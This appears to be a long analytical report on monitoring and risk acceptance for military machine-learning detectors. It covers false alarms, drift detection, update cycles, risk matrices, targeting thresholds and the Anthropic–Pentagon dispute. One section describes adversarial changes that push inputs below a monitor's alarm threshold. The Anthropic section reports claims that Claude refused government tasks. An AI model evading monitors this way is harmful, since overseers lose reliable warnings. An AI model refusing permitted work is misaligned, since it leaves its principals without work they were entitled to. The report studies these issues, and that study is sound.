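A monitor also makes errors, either by flagging a right answer (a false alarm) or by letting a wrong one through (a miss). Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images. With a loose threshold, the monitor flags 50 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. The system withholds the flagged answers, so it answers on 860 images, a coverage of 86%, and is wrong on 5.8% of them. With a strict threshold, the monitor flags 90 wrong answers and 450 right ones, which lowers the error rate to 2.2% but also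 lowers coverage to 46%.

### Where each kind of score fails

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, but this often stays high in unfamiliar conditions. There is also no confidence score to check when a detector misses an object entirely, such as a truck.

Another method measures how far a new image is from the training images by comparing their internal features, the lists of numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its answer. The monitor might compare the new image's features with those of the 50 most similar training images. This fails when the model has not learned to distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one. If launchers and trucks produce nearly the same features, for example, the monitor will not flag an unfamiliar launcher when the training images include similar trucks.

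The monitor can also check for disagreement between several models, or between a camera and a radar. But models trained only on desert footage may all miss a snow-covered tank, leaving no disagreement to detect. Different types of sensor are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they cost more, add weight and sometimes disagree for harmless reasons.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) compared several of these scores on driving data by monitoring a detector that finds road users with lidar. In 918 of 6,019 test frames, about 15%, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. The researchers measured how often each monitor gave a higher score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one; guessing would achieve 50%.

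Confidence scored 44%, worse than guessing. The researchers think this is because crowded scenes contain more objects, so the detector is more likely both to miss one and to be very confident about another. Distance from the 50 nearest training examples scored 62%. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's past misses did best, scoring 69% with one frame and 70% with four frames in sequence.

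Even the best monitor had to reject most of the frames to catch nearly all the misses. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flagged | Good frames it wrongly flagged | Coverage | Accepted frames that still contained a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no monitor) | None | 100% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 24% | 72% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 45% | 6.7% |
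| 95% | 76% | 21% | 3.6% |

At the strictest of these settings, fewer than one alarm in five was correct. Results in use would probably be worse, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test frames. They present the monitor as a low-overhead supplementary signal and do not claim that it could assure safety by itself.

### Three monitors on a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors in an aircraft landing experiment, described in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small detector to find runways in synthetic images. The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the operating envelope. The second flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation or level of detail was extreme compared with the training set. The third looked for unusual internal features in the detector.

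The detector was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The three checks together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of all images. Because the checks rejected so many correct answers, the error rate among the accepted images was still about 18%. The feature check alone produced the same error rate while accepting 89% of images. With all three checks, a pilot would see about half as many wrong answers, but each remaining answer would be only slightly more likely to be right.

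The researchers then corrupted the images. In the heaviest simulated fog, the detector was still right on 71% of images, but the image check rejected 95% of them. Under heavy digital noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The image check rejected every one, while the feature check caught only about 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the feature check examined only the objects the detector reported, so it had nothing to examine when a runway disappeared in the noise.

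The envelope check was the easiest to verify because people wrote its rules. But it relied on the aircraft's position, which would come from a system such as satellite navigation, so jamming or fake signals could defeat the check.

### Detecting gradual change over many runs

A monitor that examines one image at a time cannot tell a rare event from a lasting change. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for detecting lasting changes and tests it on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. After each run, a small neural network receives one new image and one older image and picks which is newer. If nothing has changed, it will be right half the time by chance, but if the light is fading, it will be right more often.

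The method turns these guesses into a running score that starts at 1. A right guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These numbers average to 1, so without a change the score does not tend to rise. The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 right guesses. If there has been no change, the chance of the score ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, by a theorem about such sequences.

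As simulated day turned to night, the monitor raised an alert after about 14 runs on average, compared with 161 for an earlier method. The earlier method missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. In 300 trials without a change, the monitor raised two false alarms. The researchers also tested it on a floating robot that docked by looking at a printed target. They covered a little more of the target after each attempt. The monitor raised an alert at attempt 21, before the robot first failed at attempt 30.

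This kind of monitor works for an air base or a drone fleet that repeats similar flights, as long as images from those flights reach it. It cannot protect a drone that flies into smoke for the first time. The monitor also detects any change in the images, including harmless ones, so someone still has to check whether the detector has become less accurate. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but delay true ones. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same conflict in monitors for driving software.

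### Inputs that look familiar on purpose

An opponent can target the monitor as well as the detector. *HALO* (2025) defines one such attack as a small change that brings an unfamiliar input's score below the alarm threshold. The monitor then lets the detector's unfounded answer through. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) also covers the reverse, a small change that makes a familiar input look unfamiliar. This can help an opponent who only wants the system to stop working. According to *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), earlier monitors raised many false alarms on altered familiar images, and researchers have not studied monitors' robustness enough.

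*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that small changes to an image shift its familiarity score more when the image is unfamiliar. Its defence searches for the small change that lowers each image's score the most, then uses the lowered score. The scores of unfamiliar images drop further, which makes these images easier to separate from familiar ones.

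These attacks mostly alter pixels directly, which is rarely possible in the field, so physical deception may be a bigger problem. A good decoy launcher looks like the launchers in the training set, so a monitor that measures unfamiliarity is unlikely to flag it. Such a monitor also wouldn't flag the militia's white pickups after relief workers took them over. Ferreira and colleagues expect deliberately altered inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend separate defences against them.

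### Why crews may switch a monitor off

Engineers normally set the rejection threshold on data from peacetime, when smoke and damaged cameras are rare. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images on the grounds that such images are uncommon in practice. That trade-off is reasonable for an airport but not for a front line, where smoke may be present all day.

Suppose a detector gives one answer per second, and engineers tune its monitor to flag 1% of correct answers. The crew will see about 36 false alarms an hour. If smoke affects the monitor as much as heavy fog affected the runway check, false alarms will rise to about 2,400 an hour. The crew will probably turn the monitor off or learn to ignore it, and it will not help them when the detector fails.

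Raising the threshold until the alarms stop is also risky, since real errors may stop triggering alarms too. A better method is to collect images in smoke, have people label them and check whether the detector still works on them. If it does, engineers can add those images to the monitor's reference set so that the monitor no longer treats smoke as unusual. If it does not, the alarms were justified, and the crew needs another way to identify vehicles.

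### When abstaining is safe

Abstaining is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by its harm exceeds the harm of abstaining. If stopping a supply truck on a quiet road is one-hundredth as bad as a crash, the truck should stop whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1%. If the truck is under fire and stopping is half as bad as a crash, it should stop only when the chance exceeds 50%. The same monitor is therefore much less useful under fire, even if its scores are just as accurate.

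Whether a system can safely hold back when it is unsure depends on its task as well as its environment. A drone searching for launchers can usually leave a doubtful vehicle alone and lose only an opportunity. A ship's air-defence system has no safe default, because a missile it ignores may destroy the ship and firing at an airliner may kill everyone aboard.

A system can hand a decision to a person only if the communications link works and the person has time to look. Jamming can cut the link, and a flood of alarms can leave the person too little time. An opponent who learns that a system abstains in smoke can also light fires near everything he wants to protect, instead of trying to fool the detector.

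### The race to update

Developers need to decide before deployment how they will respond to an alert. Hodge and colleagues call this the update strategy. It covers the immediate response, an assessment of how serious the alert is and the steps to correct the problem. Correcting a model in the field usually means collecting and labelling new images, retraining and retesting the model, and installing it on every machine.

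How much this helps depends on how fast the opponent changes tactics. Let T be the number of days between his changes, and U the number of days from each change until the corrected model reaches the units. If the detector is right 90% of the time when it is up to date and 50% when it is not, then

average accuracy = 90% − 40% × U/T

as long as U is less than T. If U is equal to T or longer, each update arrives after the tactic it was meant to counter has gone, and accuracy stays at 50%.

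| Days to update (U) | Opponent changes every 30 days | Opponent changes every 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 77% | 63% |
| 15 | 70% | 50% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% |

A team that takes 15 days to update benefits against the slower opponent but not against the faster one. This calculation leaves out that old tactics return, that a model that has learned several of them may handle a new one better, and that the opponent may time changes to follow each update.

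Retraining may be a small part of U. If a team needs three days to notice a problem, three to collect images, four to label them, one to train, two to test and two to install the new version, the total is 15 days. Doubling the training speed would save half a day, while using a monitor to detect the problem on the first day would save two days.

A small US Navy experiment shows both the promise of continual retraining and how limited the evidence is. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a method intended for tracking aircraft on a carrier's deck but tested on images of rotated digits. A model trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees correctly classified 100% of those rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Automatic retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range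 when the rotation increased slowly, but made no significant difference when it increased quickly.

This result fits the arithmetic above but supports it only weakly. The stated rates overlap (10 degrees per step in the "quick" trials and 5 to 20 degrees in the "slow" ones), so something other than speed may explain part of the difference. The researchers also averaged only three runs of each set.

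### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has the best-documented programme for collecting front-line data and giving it to developers. Its main platform, Avengers Labs, contains 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (dated 10 August 2026 by Janes). Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's combat information system, and show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The ministry keeps adding new frames.

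The number of frames overstates the variety, because frames from the same flight resemble each other. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in March 2026 that the labelled images came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. That is roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight. The dataset still contains much more data from recent front-line operations than most armed forces have, and private companies could hardly collect it themselves.

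The ministry says that a system trained on this data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets. It gives no breakdown by weather or type of target and does not explain how it counted the targets that the system missed. If it counted only targets that human analysts noticed, the total leaves out well-hidden vehicles and the true rate is lower. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters especially when a drone enters an area and finds a target without an operator, which is one of the uses the ministry describes.

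Another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, has data on aerial targets such as the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses. Developers can use it to train and test models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes visual and thermal images taken with different sensors, at different times of day and in different weather. This variety helps with ordinary distribution shift.

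Ukraine has begun to share Avengers Labs with allies, starting with Britain, which signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026 (UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*). Up to 12 British companies will get access at first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* says the first competition could produce models that keep drone swarms working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. It also mentions hunting submarines in the North Atlantic as a task for swarms, but images of tanks in Ukraine will be of little use for that.

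The companies will train and test their models inside the platform and cannot download the data, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays releasing the data to protect its troops. These precautions are sensible, but any delay adds to U. The precautions may also make errors harder to diagnose, because a developer who cannot look at the images may not notice that a model fails on tanks with a particular kind of roof screen.

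LB.ua adds that more than 30 Ukrainian companies are training models on the platform and that three resulting products are in use at the front. Measuring how well the update cycle works would also require knowing how long it takes to correct a model after a new Russian tactic appears and how much accuracy changes with each update.

### What can go wrong in an update

Labels are scarce even in Ukraine. The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies* reports that the country has millions of hours of drone footage. At 30 frames a second, one million hours would contain 108 billion frames, so the 5 million labelled frames are fewer than one in 20,000. Near-identical frames don't all need labels, but the team has to choose which ones to label. If it labels only vehicles that the current detector has found, the next version will learn nothing about the vehicles the current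 one misses.

Developers can save work by letting the model label the images on which it is most confident, and the Navy design adds these labels to the new training data automatically. But if the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of decoy, its successor will learn the same mistake, and an opponent may arrange scenes to cause such errors.

The data that comes back also leaves out many failures. Suppose 600 drones fly under light jamming and 90% return usable video, while 400 fly under heavy jamming and only 10% do. Heavy jamming affected 40% of the flights but appears in just 7% of the recordings. If drones hit their targets in 70% of flights under light jamming and 20% under heavy jamming, the true hit rate is 50%, but the rate calculated from the recordings is 67%. A unit that logs every launch can correct the hit rate by giving more weight to the few recordings from heavy jamming.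 It cannot recover the lost images, so the retrained model will still have few examples from the conditions in which drones fail most.

Each update can also make the model worse at something it used to do well (a regression). Goodman and colleagues guard against this by keeping a fixed test set of earlier tasks. Their system replaces the working model only if the new version meets the system's safety and performance standards and the old version either fails them or performs worse. A person must also approve the change, unless that requirement is switched off.

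Frequent releases make thorough testing laborious. A team that updates every two weeks and flies 300 trials without a failure each time, enough to show a failure rate below 1%, would need 7,800 flights a year. It can do some of the testing by running the old and new versions on the same stored images. If they give different answers on 300 out of 10,000, people need to examine only those 300 to find new mistakes. This finds regressions with little effort in conditions the team has already recorded, but it does not show how the new version will behave in others.

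When an opponent has just made a model nearly useless, waiting for full trials can do more harm than releasing an update early. The team can give the update to a few units first, compare results before installing it everywhere, and keep the old version ready to restore. Skipping even these checks is dangerous, because if the update makes the detector mistake ambulances for army trucks, a whole fleet could be making that error by the next morning.

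## How operators should judge acceptable risk

Operators deciding whether to use a machine-learning system weigh the errors it might introduce against those it might prevent, much as a team does when it sends a half-tested update to the front. It helps to work through the decision in order. Operators start with what the system will do, since a detector that points a camera can do much less harm than the same detector aiming a missile. Next they consider how much conditions differ from those tested, what harm each kind of error could do and to whom, and what they would do without the system. They then establish whether anyone could stop the system once it started making errors, and who has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

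Operators can sometimes decide early in an assessment whether a risk is acceptable. If a detector only sorts last week's photographs for an analyst who will look at all of them anyway, they need little evidence about how it performs in snow.

### The military's risk matrix

The US military usually assesses risk using the method in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). Engineers give each possible mishap a severity category and a probability level, and a table converts the pair into a risk level. The column headings below give only the main criteria.

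| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic: a death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1–10 million | Marginal: lost working days, or $100,000–1 million | Negligible: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
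| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: generally under one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", is for hazards that engineers have removed, and training or warnings alone never qualify a hazard for it. A revised edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now current and may differ in detail. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing, engineers must also apply this process to the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons.

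The method makes a team write down and rate each hazard before exposing anyone to it. But the categories are crude, since one death, a hundred deaths and the loss of a $10 million aircraft all count as catastrophic. The matrix also rates only mishaps. It leaves out the harm that an enemy launcher may do after the detector misses it, so a team that used only the matrix could lower every risk it rates by never switching the detector on.

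### When nobody knows the probability

As explained in the section on testing, a drone that completes 300 test flights without a failure could still have a failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 20.8% in the field if a fifth of its encounters there fall outside the tested conditions. If a failure could kill someone, the risk would be Medium, Serious or High on the matrix, depending on the true failure rate.

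The standard requires engineers to use the verbal descriptions when they lack numerical probabilities. Two engineers could reasonably choose "remote" and "occasional" for the same drone, and an opponent could make both ratings wrong by changing tactics. Test flights rarely settle such a disagreement. If the one-in-a-million limit applied to each flight, a team would need about three million flights without a mishap to show that a mishap was "improbable".

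The standard acknowledges this problem for software, whose probability of failure it says "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead rate software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. In the top category, "autonomous", no person or safety mechanism can reliably intervene before a mishap. In lower categories, independent safety mechanisms have time to act, or a person has to complete the command. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. Autonomous software that could kill someone needs the most, including analysis of its code. If the team omits any of that work, it must record the risk as High, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

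This method depends on who could stop the machine, which engineers can usually determine. It also accounts for jamming. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may belong in a lower category, but if it continues by default when the link fails, it belongs in the top category whenever an opponent jams it. Developers should therefore rate such a drone by what it does without a link.

However, an operator learns less from the required work when the system is a trained model than when it is ordinary software. An engineer can read every line of a detector's code without learning whether it confuses buses with launchers, because that depends on values set in training. Completing the work shows that the team was thorough, but the operator still won't know how often the model is wrong in smoke. A more practical approach is to calculate how often the model must be right to justify a particular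 action, then ask whether the evidence is strong enough to show that it is.

### How sure an operator should be before acting

Let q be the chance that an alarm is right. C_false is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_miss is the cost of leaving a real target alone. The operator doesn't know which kind of alarm this is, so each choice has an expected cost:

cost of acting = (1 − q) × C_false

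cost of holding back = q × C_miss

Acting is the better choice if its expected cost is lower, which means that (1 − q) × C_false < q × C_miss. Rearranging gives

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator never has to put a price on either.

The vehicle detector from earlier sections is right in 88.5% of its alarms when 30% of vehicles are military, and in 15.4% when only 1% are, as on the refugee road. The table shows when each figure is high enough.

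| Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Alarms that must be right | Met at 15.4%? | Met at 88.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Equal | 50% | No | Yes |
| Five times | 83.3% | No | Yes |
| Ten times | 90.9% | No | No |
| Twenty times | 95.2% | No | No |

Suppose an alarm only sends a second drone to take a closer look. A false alarm then wastes a short flight, which the operator might consider a tenth as bad as letting a launcher escape. The detector is good enough for this use even on the refugee road. If an alarm triggers a missile strike, a false one may kill a family, which the operator might consider 20 times worse than letting a launcher escape. The detector is not good enough for that use on either road.

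The answer depends heavily on the ratio of harm between a false alarm and a miss, which is a moral and military judgement. At 88.5%, firing passes the test if a false alarm is less than about 7.7 times as bad as a miss, so someone keen to fire could justify it by choosing a ratio of seven. Commanders can guard against this by setting the ratio before they see the detector's output.

Checking alarms with a second drone can also supply the evidence needed for the action with the higher threshold. In the 30% case, 1,000 vehicles produce 270 correct alarms and 35 false ones. If the second drone had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 243 of the correct alarms and about 2 of the false ones. More than 99% of the confirmed alarms would then be correct, above the 95.2% threshold.

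But if the second drone carries the same detector and looks from the same side, it will probably repeat many of the first drone's mistakes. If 11 of the 35 false alarms were decoys that fooled the detector every time, the share of correct alarms would fall just short of the threshold. A second look helps much more if it uses a different kind of sensor. Any second look also takes time, during which a real launcher may drive away.

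Operators need to estimate q from the local base rate and from tests in similar conditions, rather than use the detector's own confidence, which stays as high on the refugee road as it was in testing. Some of the false alarms on that road would show confidence above 95.2% and appear to justify firing. If the estimate is a range and an opponent can influence where the true value falls within it, it is safer to use the low end.

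### Limits that no cost ratio removes

The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

The cost rule contains none of these limits. If a commander judged a miss to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would drop to 4.8%, and the alarms on the refugee road would exceed it. Firing at every alarm there would mean attacking about five civilian vehicles for each military one, and placing a higher value on the launchers would not make that lawful. Operators should therefore rule out unlawful actions first and use the threshold only to choose among the rest. The Department of Defense's safety standard likewise does not override applicable law.

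A strike can also be unlawful even when the detector is right. If it correctly identifies a launcher parked beside a full bus, someone still has to decide whether the harm to the passengers would be excessive.

### What happens without the system

The threshold compares acting on an alarm with doing nothing, but the operator may have other choices, such as a hand-flown drone or artillery, which can also hit the wrong target.

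Suppose a hand-flown drone hits its target in 15% of flights and something it should not hit in 0.5%. With terminal guidance, the figures are 70% and 2%. A guided flight is four times as likely to end in a wrongful hit. But for every 100 targets destroyed, the hand-flown drones cause about 3.3 wrongful hits and the guided ones about 2.9, because the unit needs far fewer flights. If the unit uses the drones it saves to attack more targets, the total number of wrongful hits will still go up. Comparisons per flight, per target destroyed and per month can therefore favour different systems, and an operator should look at all of them.

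Ukraine's use of autonomy makes most sense when the software is compared with the available alternative. Its forces have thousands more drones than trained operators, according to the defence analyst John Arquilla in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, so one person often guides several drones into the battle area and identifies targets before the software takes over for the strike. When Russian jamming cuts the link, a drone without this software is often lost. A force defending its own territory may also consider each miss very serious, since the tank it fails to stop may reach a town.

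This kind of necessity is a good argument for terminal guidance against a target that a person has already chosen, but a weaker one for letting software search for targets on its own. An urgent need makes a miss more harmful and so lowers the threshold, but it doesn't make the detector any better at telling a tank from a tractor.

### How much damage before anyone can stop it

Two systems with the same error rate can carry very different risks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) measures risk by "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's power, speed, range and ammunition supply, and on how long a person needs to notice the problem and intervene.

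Scharre imagines the same faulty targeting software in several weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the operator already expects to find. The fault could make it hit the wrong object, but the operator could then stop firing more missiles. Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and crashes into one, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to find a wrong target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If that drone had to ask a person before each shot, its operator could halt it after the first mistake.

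Identical systems can also fail together. Scharre recounts that all the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had missed the fault, which every aircraft shared. People's mistakes tend to vary more, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same error at once.

An average error rate can hide this risk. Suppose human crews carry out 1,000 strikes per operation, each with an independent 2% chance of being aimed at the wrong target. They will usually make between 11 and 29 wrong strikes per operation. Suppose instead that autonomous drones carry out the strikes and make no errors in 99 operations out of 100, but in the other, an untested condition causes them to choose the wrong target every time. The drones average 10 wrong strikes per operation, half the human average, but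 their worst operation has 1,000.

Being able to stop the drones would reduce that harm even if the software were no more accurate. If they make 60 strikes an hour and a person can halt them all within ten minutes of the first error, an operation would have at most about 10 wrong strikes. This works only if the person notices the error and the command to stop gets through. Where jamming could block that command, commanders have to set limits before launch, such as on the area, the flight time or the number of missiles. They could also put different models on different drones, although models with the same training data may share the same weakness.

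In 2016, Scharre could still write that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, and he assumed they would usually work as intended. His argument about shared failure still holds. But differences among people protect a force less than he suggests if everyone relies on the same source. For example, a hundred planners who consult one outdated database may all choose the same wrong target.

### When people defer to the software

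A person who reviews each alarm can stop many errors, but only if they are willing to disagree with the software. In the earlier example, a reviewer raised the share of alarms on the refugee road that were correct from 15% to 63%. Suppose the reviewer is tired, has learned to trust the detector, and approves 99% of correct alarms and 80% of false ones, up from 10%. The share that are correct then falls to about 18%, only slightly better than the 15% without any review.

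An operator can measure how carefully reviewers check alarms by mixing in known false alarms and counting how many the reviewers approve. Without this test, a high approval rate could mean either that the software is good or that the reviewers aren't looking carefully.

A US Air Force experiment called DASH-2 shows how speed makes review harder. Planners had to plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans were workable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would need to know sensors well to catch them.

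The tools wrote each plan about 400 times as fast as the staff, but a commander's wait for a usable plan also depends on how long people take to check it. If a person needs five minutes to check each AI plan, checking all ten will take 50 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three. Using the tools and checking all ten plans saves time only if each check takes less than about 96 seconds, assuming that the human plans need no separate check. A hurried planner may be tempted to skip the check, particularly if the first few plans looked fine.

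The result is poor evidence of what a finished tool could do, because the developers had only two weeks to build theirs, and Claude said a real system would take longer. The Air Force also claimed that AI in an earlier trial, DASH-1, made planning seven times faster without making more mistakes than people did. The account of DASH-2 doesn't say how many unworkable plans the AI and the staff each produced, so readers can't calculate which had the higher error rate.

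### The strike on an Iranian school

Arquilla describes a much more serious failure, a strike that killed 150 people, including 120 children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on the first day of the US air campaign against Iran in 2026. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. He reports that the error was blamed on AI, in particular the Maven Smart System, for using data from before the school opened a decade earlier. People approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images.

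AI's role in the strike remains unproven. Arquilla cites no investigation and doesn't identify who blamed the software. Maven might have proposed the school as a target, or it might only have displayed an entry that people had put on a list years earlier. In the second case, the same strike could have happened without the software. Investigators would need to know when someone last updated the record, what the software added to it and what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

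If old data was the cause, a more accurate detector would probably not have helped, because it could have recognised the building correctly while the record of the building's use was wrong. The militia's white pickups posed the same kind of problem.

Requiring a recent image before any strike on a fixed target would address the problem whatever role AI played. The added work is modest. If each check took ten minutes, checking 500 targets a day would take about 83 hours, or 11 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

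Arquilla blames the pace of the campaign. He calculates that about 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each, and that an Air Force goal of 1,000 an hour would leave under four seconds. These figures assume that one team handles every target in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly an hour for each target at 500 a day, but only 72 seconds at 1,000 an hour. His claim that people tend to defer to the machine is plausible, but he infers it from civilian deaths in Iran and Gaza. Bad data or a willingness to accept more civilian deaths could also have caused those, so they don't show how often reviewers approved a target because the software proposed it.

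### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its leaders in a strategy dated 9 January 2026 to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy orders officials to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. It also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

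Delay is risky because the enemy may have changed tactics again by the time an update arrives. The strategy rightly aims to collect feedback within days and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Many military uses of AI also do little harm if they fail. If a model writes a poor summary of a maintenance manual, a mechanic can check the manual itself.

But the strategy ranks the two risks once for the whole department, even though an error does far more harm in some tasks than in others. Moving fast may be right for the summary but wrong for a weapon that selects its own targets. The 30-day target also leaves little time for physical trials. Supporting a claim of under 1% failures takes 300 failure-free flights, so a team that could fly ten tests a day would need all 30 days and have no time left to fix anything.

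Skipping a test is also an operational risk. A commander who skips one to field a detector a month early gains a month of use, but may lose much more if the test would have caught a dangerous fault. Estimating what the test is likely to find, and how much harm it would prevent, would help the commander decide whether it is worth a month's delay.

### Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

The strategy also directs officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

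Amodei accepts some autonomy in weapons. He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thinks fully autonomous ones may eventually be critical to national defence. He says that Anthropic offered to work with the department to make its models more reliable, but that the department did not accept.

A developer may know its models' weaknesses better than anyone else, but Amodei's statement contains no test results, so outsiders can't check his judgement. The statement concerns large general-purpose models, so it is not evidence about a small detector trained for one task. It also describes the models of February 2026, and later ones would need their own tests.

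The Pentagon has its own reliability argument, which is that a commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know it won't refuse a task halfway through, and a supplier that can restrict what its model does might cause such a refusal. In March, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using the company's products in defence work.

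Two courts have reached different results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security tasks (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that whether the law applies depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

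*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk because it thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

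Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two rulings concern the government's power over a supplier. They don't settle whether a frontier model can safely choose targets, but trials could help. The two sides would have to agree on a task and on test conditions, including jamming and decoys, and each would have to state the highest rate of wrongful strikes it would accept. They might still disagree about that rate, but their dispute would be narrower than one about reliability in general.

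### Risk to soldiers and risk to civilians

Suppose driverless trucks on a supply route would save two soldiers' lives a year but kill one more civilian. There would be one fewer death overall, so the trucks are the better choice if every death counts equally. Many people would still hesitate, because the army would be protecting its own members by moving some of the danger to people who had no say in the decision. The army might keep much of the benefit with less risk to civilians by having soldiers drive through villages and letting the software drive only between them.

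Critics of autonomous weapons emphasize this difference between soldiers and civilians. Soldiers have training, protective equipment and a commander who is responsible for them. A family on the refugee road has none of these and gains nothing if the detector works. In a 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV proposed a limit meant to prevent lethal weapons that operate without a person in the loop. Arquilla supports this limit and thinks everyone could agree to it for weapons of mass destruction and the strategic bombing of civilian infrastructure, but he welcomes autonomous drones that support troops in battle.

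Refusing to use a system can also put civilians in danger. If a detector is the only means of finding a launcher that fires at a city, a miss harms civilians too. It therefore helps to record separately how many soldiers and how many civilians each kind of error is likely to harm, and on which side. Combining these counts into a single C_false and C_miss at the start would hide who bears the risk.

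Under the US safety standard, a representative of a system's users must formally agree before officials accept a Serious or High risk from fielding it. The standard also directs engineers to consider harm to the public when they identify hazards, but it does not require anyone to agree on behalf of the people outside the force who may be hurt. A military lawyer or a civilian-harm specialist with the power to object could partly represent those people, but would still work for the force that wants to use the system.

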